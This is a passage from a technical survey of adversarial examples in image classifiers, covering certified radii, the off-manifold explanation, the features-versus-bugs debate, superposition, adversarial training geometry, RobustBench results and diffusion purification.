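A certified L2 radius also covers only small L∞ changes. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes equally, a radius of 0.58 allows a change of about 2.7 brightness levels. Covering the usual eight levels requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, certifying that radius would require about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. With σ = 1, a p_A of 96% would be enough, but the network would have to classify images through noise with a typical length of 55, as long as the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised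 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because the underlying network handles noise badly. Training the network on noisy images helps.

### How far apart the bounds are

For a smoothed classifier, a certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error, and an attack gives an upper bound. If the certified radius is 0.58 and an attack changes the vote at 1.2, the nearest error is between those distances. For most networks that researchers attack, only the upper bound is known. The CIFAR-10 network that He and colleagues trained on adversarial examples had an error within about 0.83 of a test image on average, but their experiments don't rule out much closer errors.

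In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including randomised smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training's robust accuracy against attacks on CIFAR-10, at least for large changes to the image. They were comparing different networks, so the gap may come partly from the networks and partly from the looseness of the proofs.

Other proofs do without sampling and return to the linear distance formula. If the gap between two logits can nowhere shrink faster than L per unit of distance, the boundary between those classes is at least

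(z_y − zₖ) / L

away. For a linear classifier, L is the norm of the weight difference and the bound is exact. For a network, L has to hold everywhere, including far from any photograph. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and gains on the correct class at a rate of 4 all the way to the boundary, which is 0.5 away. If the rate reaches 40 in some distant part of the input space, a proof that uses this single L guarantees only 0.05. One remedy is to build networks whose slope stays small everywhere, and *LipNeXt* extends this approach to networks with billions of weights.

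## Whether the nearest errors lie off the manifold

A successful attack produces a misclassified image but doesn't show whether that image is on the data manifold. According to the off-manifold explanation of adversarial examples, the nearest errors lie off the manifold and exist because training didn't determine the network's outputs there. If this is right, ordinary attacks, which can change the pixels in any direction, should leave the manifold, and attacks confined to it should find far fewer errors, mostly on images that people would also find hard to classify.

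Even a random step leads almost entirely off the manifold, so ordinary attacks probably leave it too. Attacks confined to the manifold are a better test of whether leaving it causes the errors.

### Attacks on letters and digits

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran both tests on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. A program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, shifts, shears, scales and rotates it, and draws it as a 28 × 28 image. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image.

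They attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then adjusted the six numbers to find the nearest image on the manifold. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the adversarial example's distance from the manifold was practically the length of the change.

A random change would give nearly the same result. On average, six directions out of 784 contain less than 1% of its squared length, so its distance to the manifold would be about 99.6% of its length. Stutz and colleagues also tested EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, approximating the manifold by the flat space through each image's 50 nearest neighbours. A random change's distance to that space would be about 97% of its length. These measurements confirm that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but they are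 not evidence that networks are unusually steep in off-manifold directions.

To search along the manifold, the researchers changed the numbers used to generate an image, not its pixels. An error counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one for the new image. EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces) have no known generating program, so the researchers trained a generator for each class. Each generator encodes an image as a short list of numbers and can turn that list back into an image.

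On-manifold adversarial examples existed on all four datasets but were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. Ordinary attacks added what looked like noise, while on-manifold attacks made recognisable edits, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by a search. The difference between the two attacks fits the off-manifold explanation, since additional images constrain how the network classifies points on the manifold but not points away from it.

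On CelebA, the researchers also measured the average size of the change, which led to the same conclusion as the success rate. This second measurement is useful because ordinary attacks with a limit of 0.3 may succeed so often that their success rate can't reveal improvements.

### Learned generators as stand-ins for the manifold

A learned generator can produce images that don't belong to the dataset, so an error found by searching over its inputs may actually lie off the manifold. It can also fail to produce some real images, in which case the attack misses any errors among them.

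Stutz and colleagues ran into the first problem even with simple letters, when one attack produced an irregular "A" that was not strictly on the manifold. Most of their on-manifold adversarial examples for CelebA were not very realistic. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the generated errors not being close enough to real ones.

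Training on the on-manifold adversarial examples reduced test error substantially on FONTS, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where the manifold is harder to learn. When a search over shifts, rotations and similar transformations replaced the generator, the benefit returned on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the generator's inaccuracy had probably limited it.

For colour photographs, a generator's errors can be much larger than the adversarial changes being studied. For example, Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder for CIFAR-10 could approximate the directions along the manifold, but its reconstructions were too far from the originals to show whether an adversarial example was still on the manifold.

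Kindermans and Staats separately object that using one generator per class treats the classes as disconnected manifolds, although some handwritten 7s are indistinguishable from 1s. The attack's search space then excludes the true boundary between the classes, so nobody can measure how close an error is to that boundary.

Attackers defeated several defences that relied on a learned manifold to correct or reject altered images. Kindermans and Staats blame these failures on the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than on the off-manifold hypothesis itself.

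### A task with exact labels

The Squiggles dataset avoids these problems because, after any change to the hidden numbers, its program can recompute whether the curve crosses itself. Kindermans and Staats used a version with 1,200 hidden numbers per curve. The program draws each image from only 100 points along the curve, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in an input space of 3,600.

They wanted to rule out a shortage of training data as the cause of errors, so they trained ResNet34, a convolutional network, on 66 million curves without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. The same amount of training on only about 33,000 distinct curves gave 89.35%. They then ran PGD on the trained network, once on the pixels and once on the hidden numbers:

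| Test on Squiggles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Most effective attack along the manifold | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, L2 limit of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Same pixel attack on a network trained with noise | 92.84% |

A pixel change of length 0.15 is very hard to see. Confining the attack to the manifold reduced the share of errors from 87% to 5%. Of the nine sizes of on-manifold change tested, the most effective was fairly small. Larger changes more often altered the true label and could make the curve easier to classify.

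The 5% could still be an underestimate. The attack searched for a change in the network's answer, and the researchers recomputed the true label only afterwards. A search that also kept the true label fixed might find more errors.

To test whether the misclassified curves were nearly ambiguous, they estimated how far the hidden numbers had to move before the true label changed. This distance was below 0.019, the smallest they tested, for 6% of ordinary curves and 53% of curves that the network misclassified without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves, though not as close as those misclassified without an attack. Pixel attacks, by contrast, succeeded on almost any curve, including those with an obvious crossing.

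If leaving the manifold causes the errors, training on points around it should remove them. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a typical length of 4.8 to the training images, and accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly on difficult curves, but most of their effect came from the part of the change that led off the manifold.

With images of 120 × 120 pixels, the best on-manifold attack lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%, while the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The curves still had the same hidden numbers, so the larger images added dimensions only off the manifold.

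Squiggles provides the strongest support for the off-manifold explanation, but it has exact labels and practically unlimited data, and the explanation need not hold for every dataset. In the task with two spheres in 500 dimensions, for example, a search confined to the manifold found network errors near most points.

### Distances inside the network

An image that is off the manifold in pixel space could still produce activations similar to those of ordinary images. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) examined this in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*. They used four kinds of attack to generate about 12,000 adversarial examples for each of three networks: two MNIST networks and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

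At every hidden layer, researchers looked up an adversarial example's nearest neighbours among the training images of two classes, the correct one and the one the network had chosen. In early layers, most neighbours usually belonged to the correct class. For examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD), nearly all the neighbours belonged to the wrong class by the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network. For examples made by attacks that minimise the L1 or L2 norm of the perturbation, the correct class often still had the majority near the last hidden layer.

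The size of the change may explain part of this difference. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm of the perturbation was 1.46 for PGD and 0.21 for the attack that minimises that norm. The minimising attack stops just across the decision boundary, where the activations can still resemble those of the correct class, while PGD can continue well past the boundary.

A two-dimensional map of the activations also showed adversarial examples mixed in with test images, whereas noise images that the network confidently assigned to a class formed a separate group. This doesn't contradict the off-manifold explanation, because the network may turn an off-manifold change into activations that ordinary images also produce. The neighbour counts can't test the explanation directly either, since they compare two classes and don't measure how far an example is from both.

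### Adversarial changes that predict real labels

According to the off-manifold explanation, the network's response to an adversarial change is an error that training failed to correct. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the response is often correct given the data, because the change alters patterns that people can't see but that help predict the labels of real photographs.

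"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

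To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They labelled the image with that wrong class and trained a new network on the result. A person looking at the new training set would think that every label was wrong. They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
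|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong class for all images of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is the most informative result. Suppose every altered cat is labelled "dog". A network that relied only on visible content would learn to label cats as dogs, and would get every real cat wrong. To reach 43.7%, the actual network must have learned from the adversarial changes, and what it learned must also apply to real photographs.

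The earlier example of cats and trucks with faint brightness differences shows how this can happen. An attacker gives cats the brightness pattern of trucks and labels them "truck", and does the reverse with trucks. A new classifier trained on these images learns the correct brightness pattern for each class but the wrong outline. On a real photograph, the brightness pattern therefore points to the correct class and the outline to the wrong one, and the classifier's answer depends on which has more influence.

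Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that when labels are chosen at random, the attack may also shift visible features slightly towards the new label. A network can learn from even a slight shift, since those features are otherwise unrelated to a random label. He estimates that robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This explanation fails when the new label is a fixed wrong class, because the visible features point so strongly to the wrong answer that a small shift can't reverse them.

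Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse experiment. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations in its second-to-last layer for both images. Ordinary training on the altered photographs produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robust accuracy on the original test set. When they used a standard network to make the images, robust accuracy was close to zero. So changing the training data alone can make a network more robust.

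These results are evidence against frozen random weights being the main cause in such networks. If the adversarial changes lay only in directions in which photographs never vary, learning to recognise them would not help the new network classify real photographs. It would instead rely on the visible content and assign the wrong label.

But the results don't show that adversarial examples lie on the manifold. If a tenth of a change's length lies along the manifold, the changed image is still 99.5% of that length away from it. A new network could learn something useful from that small part, and measurements like those on FONTS would barely detect it.

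### Adversarial examples without shared features

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples carry no such features. He trained a target network and ten further networks on CIFAR-10, all ResNet18s with different random starts. His attack looked for a change that made the target network choose a certain wrong class while the other ten still gave the correct answer. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, he compared it with standard PGD:

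| Measure | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Makes a newly trained network choose the same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on real images after training on relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row shows the result of repeating the experiment with one fixed wrong label for each class. After training on Nakkiran's examples, the new network gave 75.9% of real test images the wrong label assigned to their class in training. It had learned to label images by their visible content and had learned almost nothing useful from the adversarial changes.

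Nakkiran describes the gradient as having a part along the manifold, which carries features, and a random part that leads off it. His attack is meant to use only the random part, but it excludes whatever the other ten networks respond to, whether on or off the manifold, because it doesn't measure the manifold. It also makes those networks more confident in the original class, so it may add faint features of that class. This could make the images look less informative about the wrong class than if the attack had only removed the wrong class's features.

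A second experiment removes non-robust features from the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify almost every test image. The cause is overfitting, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images.

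He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. If we add to a robust feature a term that is zero on every photograph but grows steeply off the manifold, the new feature is just as useful on photographs, but an attacker can easily reverse it. Linear classifiers with frozen weights have this kind of feature. It is useful and non-robust by the formal definition, although the added term carries no information about the label.

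Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework allows such combinations, but say their experiments rule them out as the explanation for the results. If an attack reversed only the uninformative term, the new network would learn nothing from it that applied to real photographs.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claim that fixing such bugs won't be enough while networks also rely on non-robust features. They add that examples which don't transfer, and from which a new network can't learn anything, strengthen the evidence for a link between transfer and shared features.

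*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) says that the sceptics largely replicated and extended the original findings. That is fair for standard attacks, but the central experiment failed in Nakkiran's version.

### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Here a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and the activations are roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with n neurons can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from any given image, the network can store more than n features by using nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition.

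The overlap causes interference. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ its strength, a later layer that looks for feature j receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary images few features are present, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference has the same effect on feature j.

Suppose 100 features of unit length are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. A change of length 1 in the feature strengths can therefore move the reading of that feature by up to √5 ≈ 2.2, compared with 1 without superposition. This is a modest gain, but an attacker may be able to repeat it at every layer.

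*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks with more superposition were easier to attack, but left uncertain how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature was present. Rarer features led to more superposition and, generally, to larger reconstruction errors under attack. The exception was that networks were less vulnerable than the trend when they arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

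Superposition can't be measured directly in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long learned list. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders approximated the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

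Both findings have other possible explanations. Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore non-robust features, and having fewer features to store would reduce superposition as a side effect. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation. Gorton and Lewis say they can't determine how much superposition contributes without a way to change it in real networks.

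In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) control superposition in an artificial task. A linear network has to decide which of several groups of inputs has the largest total, but its middle layer has fewer dimensions than there are groups. The best change for moving from class s to class t is then proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

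where W maps the inputs to the middle layer and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The changes found by PGD matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

This model also explains why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs of different classes varied independently, each training run arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs of neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 98% transferred.

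Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. They compared each attack's effect on the classes other than the original and the target with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some agreement is unavoidable with two dimensions, because the same two numbers determine all ten logits. The network with the two-dimensional layer also classified only 58.7% of test images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten dimensions.

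These measurements describe the pattern of an attack, not the distance to the nearest error. Standard CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, although networks trained with strong weight decay can end up using only a few of those dimensions. ResNet18 has 512 dimensions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the class directions must overlap.

### Which accounts conflict

Whether the feature account conflicts with the off-manifold explanation depends on what "off the manifold" means. If it means directions in which photographs never vary, the relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks must also use directions in which photographs do vary. If it means that the resulting image could not be a photograph, both accounts can be true. For example, a photograph of a cat with a truck's faint brightness pattern added to it is off the manifold, even though that pattern helps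 to recognise real trucks.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) support the view that the nearest errors lie off the manifold in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. They prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a larger gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data makes the network more vulnerable in off-manifold directions without affecting its accuracy on new data. This agrees with what Melamed and colleagues found for data in a flat subspace.

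*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) brings the two accounts closer by defining on-manifold directions as those along which the data vary a lot and off-manifold directions as those along which they vary little, regardless of whether either kind helps with classification. It links vulnerability to classes that are hard to separate along the on-manifold directions and to ill-conditioning, where large differences in variance between directions make gradient descent learn some weights much more slowly than others.

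Suppose cats and trucks overlap almost completely in a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but their averages are 0.4 apart in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses the second direction is right 98% of the time, but a change of 0.2 in that direction moves the average cat to the boundary. By this definition the change is off-manifold, yet it alters a useful non-robust feature. If the classes were far apart in the first direction, a classifier could do well without the second.

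Superposition describes what happens inside a network, so adversarial examples could still lie off the manifold. Stevinson and colleagues expect them to, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations that an attacker uses. Their account conflicts with the feature account over where brittleness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues trace it to features in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it.

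Either cause can occur without the other. A linear classifier that separates cats from trucks by brightness uses only one direction, so it has no superposition, but it is easy to fool. In the artificial task with groups of inputs, vulnerability disappeared when the middle layer was wide enough, so the data alone didn't cause it. Overfitting was enough to cause vulnerability on Nakkiran's black and white images, so neither cause is needed to explain it.

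An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, so removing one cause of errors may still leave errors nearby from other causes. Nakkiran's attack had to avoid changes that fooled ten other networks, but it still succeeded 98.6% of the time within the same limit of 8/255.

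## What changes when training covers points off the manifold

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to know which of these weaknesses a network has. It searches for changes that fool the network in its current state, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

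Here θ stands for the weights, E for the average over training images x with labels y, and L for the loss. Ordinary training lowers the loss at each photograph, while adversarial training lowers the highest loss within ε of it.

Each training step begins with the weights fixed, while projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the worst change to every image in a batch. An ordinary gradient step then adjusts the weights with those changes fixed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that this takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training when PGD takes ten steps. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes the added computation as an obstacle to larger training runs.

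The linear classifier with 3,000 untrained weights shows how the maximum affects directions that ordinary training ignores. If an attacker can move an image by an L2 distance of ε, the worst change lowers the correct class's score by ε · ‖w‖₂, so the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−y · s(x) + ε · ‖w‖₂))

The untrained weights are part of ‖w‖₂, so they now affect the loss. In the example, the cat's score is 2 and the norm of w is 5.8. The ordinary loss is 0.13 regardless of the untrained weights. With ε = 0.5, the worst change lowers the score to −0.9 and raises the loss to 1.25. If the untrained weights were zero, the score would fall only to 1 and the loss would be 0.31. Adversarial training therefore shrinks these weights. Training on noise also shrinks them, but much more weakly.

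The same term penalises reliance on faint differences between classes, such as a slight difference in brightness between cats and trucks, because an attacker can easily reverse them. But these differences help the network classify unaltered photographs, so its accuracy on those photographs is likely to fall.

Adversarial training pushes the nearest errors farther away. In He, Li and Song's experiments, attacks found errors at an average L2 distance of about 0.18 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one.

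### A tube around the data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) describe a robust classifier as one that correctly labels every point within ε of the data manifold. The points within ε of a class's manifold form a tube around it, and all of them should get that class's label. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, but the tube has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, much as the insulation around a thin wire fills three dimensions. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between two classes, their tubes don't overlap, and a boundary halfway between the classes labels every point in them correctly.

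Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the training images. Suppose the manifold is a flat, k-dimensional piece of a D-dimensional input space, and the training images form a regular grid on it. The grid is just fine enough that every point of the manifold is within ε of an image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls then fill at most this share of the tube:

π^(k/2) · (√k/2)ᵏ · Γ((D − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1)

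The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. The formula gives the following shares:

| Manifold | Input space | Largest share of the tube covered |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 dimensions | 79% |
| Line | 3 dimensions | 67% |
| Line | 3,072 dimensions | 2.3% |
| 2-dimensional sheet | 3,072 dimensions | 0.1% |
| 20-dimensional sheet | 3,072 dimensions | about 10⁻²⁰ |

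The 79% is the share of a strip that a row of touching discs fills. In high dimensions, the share falls sharply because nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface. A point on that surface is inside a ball only if it is directly above a training image, because anywhere else the nearest training image is slightly more than ε away.

Comparing volumes makes it seem easier for an attacker to escape the region covered by training than it is. Suppose ε is 1 and every point of a flat manifold is within 0.6 of a training image. The balls of radius ε around the training images then cover everything within √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the manifold. If the manifold has 20 dimensions, this inner tube has only about 10⁻²⁹⁶ of the volume of the full tube, which extends to ε, but an attacker starting on the manifold still has to move 80% of ε to leave the inner tube.

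The number of images needed is a more serious problem. If the manifold is a 20-dimensional cube with sides ten times as long as ε, covering it with balls of radius ε centered on a grid of images takes about 10²⁷ images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, too few for the balls around them to cover even the manifold. A network's robustness on new photographs therefore depends on how it generalizes beyond the balls.

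Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a method that guarantees correct labels inside the balls around the training images and nothing outside them. They compare it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. For two parallel k-dimensional sheets, adversarial training under this model needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many images as the nearest-neighbour classifier, about a thousand times as many when k is 20. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer because the region closest to each image extends far perpendicular to the manifold.

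This advantage doesn't make nearest neighbours a good choice for photographs, because they compare images by pixel distance, as radial-basis-function networks do. The model of adversarial training also describes a worst case, in which a network behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks don't behave this way, or they would have almost no robust accuracy on test images.

### Robustness in one norm and not in another

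The shape of the tube and the best boundary both depend on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with two concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, as in the 500-dimensional task described earlier, the best boundary under the L2 norm lies halfway between the spheres, 0.15 from each. The best boundary under the L∞ norm comes within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, or 0.014 in 3,072 dimensions.

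The L∞ boundary is that close at the poles of the inner sphere, where only one coordinate differs from zero. From a point just above a pole, an attacker can reach the outer sphere by changing every coordinate slightly. These changes add up to a large L2 distance, but the L∞ distance is only the largest of them, so in L∞ the outer sphere is about as near as the inner one.

But poles are exceptional. At a random point on the inner sphere, many coordinates contribute to the vector's length, and a path straight outward crosses the L∞ boundary only after about 0.14. The theorem proves that no boundary is best everywhere in both norms, but it doesn't imply that robustness in one norm greatly reduces robustness in the other for most images.

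Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite MNIST tests by Schott and colleagues, who attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes. Its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to 0% under attacks limited only by the number of pixels they changed. Schott and colleagues' own network kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 8% under L∞ attacks.

Schott and colleagues described the first of these results as overfitting to the L∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network learned exactly the kind of boundary it was trained to learn. The black-or-white thresholds that Ford and colleagues observed in an adversarially trained MNIST network would produce the same result, because a large change to a few pixels crosses them.

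### Where robust accuracy stands

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was still one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with 70.69% and 71.07% for the best two entries from 2023 and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The table compares the leading networks with the most accurate ordinary ones. The ImageNet row and all the figures for ordinary networks come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026); the rest come from RobustBench.

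| Images and L∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet limit is only half the CIFAR limit, so the 62.12% doesn't mean that ImageNet networks are almost as robust as CIFAR-10 networks. That figure also comes from AutoAttack alone, which may have overestimated the network's robustness. The network includes MeanSparse, a step added after training to suppress small variations in the activations. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Attacks adapted to MeanSparse then lowered it to 73.10%, erasing the apparent gain.

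The overestimate on ImageNet is probably small. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with the same architecture, Swin-L, but without MeanSparse. They tested 1,000 images, so the figure is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points.

The most accurate ordinary networks often differ in design from the robust ones, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used exact matches.

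Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. To estimate how much further larger training runs could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the loss with

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Mᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, M is the number of training images, and the other constants come from the fit. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. As N and M grow, the first two terms vanish and only E is left. With perfect synthetic images, this remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

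Approaching that limit would be impractical with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then used to train large models. Their estimate extrapolates by almost a factor of a billion, so the computation required and the limit itself are both uncertain.

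People may not do much better than 90% on this test either. From a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of images altered by AutoAttack no longer look like their original class. One attack changed an image of a horse so that people no longer called it a horse. If the estimate is right, the leading network is about 16 percentage points behind people rather than 26, and a limit of 8/255 is too large to guarantee that an image keeps its label. Earlier work found that changes designed to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people than changes designed to fool ordinary ones.

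### Test images far from the training data

If adversarial training mainly protects the surroundings of the training images, it should protect unusual test images less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), using networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They used a network to convert each image to a list of features, then measured each test image's average distance to its nearest training images in feature space.

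On CIFAR-10, robustness declined steadily as this distance grew. On MNIST, most test digits were close to the training digits, and the network was robust on most of them. The tube picture predicts this pattern, but the cause may instead be that unusual photographs are harder to classify, which would put them closer to the decision boundary even if training had covered them better.

Zhang and colleagues define blind spots as images that are far from the training data but that people and the network still classify correctly. They estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are blind spots. This estimate adds little to what the network's robust accuracy showed, because PGD had already reduced the network's accuracy from 87% to less than 50%.

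In a more informative experiment, they multiplied every pixel value in images of digits by a number close to 1 and added a number close to 0, which slightly changed the contrast or gave the digit a grey background. Accuracy barely fell, but Carlini and Wagner's attack could now fool the network with small changes. Networks trained to have provable guarantees on their training images had the same weakness.

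A threshold could explain why such a slight shift in background brightness matters. Suppose a network counts a pixel as ink if its value is above 0.35, and an attacker can change each value by 0.3. A black background pixel can only reach 0.3, but a grey one that starts at 0.1 can reach 0.4, so the attacker can draw ink anywhere on a grey background. Training on black backgrounds wouldn't push the threshold higher.

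More training images should leave fewer blind spots, and the RobustBench results are consistent with this. On the CIFAR-10 list, one training method reaches 57.09% robust accuracy without synthetic images and 67.73% with 20 million. The networks differ slightly in size and shape, but the larger network has the lower robust accuracy, so size is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Moving an input back to the manifold

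Another remedy, diffusion purification, corrects the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The defender adds random noise to the input, which obscures the attacker's pattern, and then runs the model in many small steps that each remove some of the noise. These steps produce an image that resembles the training photographs, and only this final image is given to the classifier.

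For data in a flat subspace, an ideal purifier would completely remove any change perpendicular to the subspace, because such a change contains no information about the original image. In the linear example, the untrained weights would then have no effect. If we ignore any noise left along the subspace, the distance to the nearest error would rise from 0.34 to 1 without retraining.

Even an ideal purifier couldn't undo a change along the manifold, because the altered image is another plausible photograph. Adding more noise obscures larger adversarial changes, but it erases details that distinguish one class from another, and the purifier may replace them with details from the wrong class.

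Real purifiers have a further weakness because the purifier and classifier together form a new function from pixels to labels, with its own error set. An attacker can search for a change that the purifier turns into a misclassified image. This search is hard because the gradient must pass through many denoising steps and varies with the random noise. A weak attack can therefore fail even when errors are nearby, as happened with the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

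Attacks designed for diffusion purification follow the gradient through the denoising steps and average it over several runs. They have found errors that standard attacks missed, which lowered the measured robustness of purification. Purification may still push some errors away, but robust accuracy measured without such attacks cannot be compared with the figures for adversarial training.

### Gradients that resemble the object

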